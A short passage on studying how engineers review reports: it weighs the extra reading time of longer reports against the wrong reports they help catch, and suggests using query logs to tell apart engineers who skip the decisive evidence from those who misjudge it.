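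The researchers should also record how much time engineers spend on correct reports and how many of those they reject. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 reports are wrong, and the longer report takes five extra minutes to read and helps engineers catch 20 more of the wrong ones. The extra reading would take about 83 hours per 1,000 reports, which is well worth it if each wrong report wastes 40 hours but not if each wastes two.

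Query logs would also show which engineers never opened the decisive evidence and which opened it but still accepted the wrong report. A better report or a required check might help the first group, while the second needs training on that type of failure.
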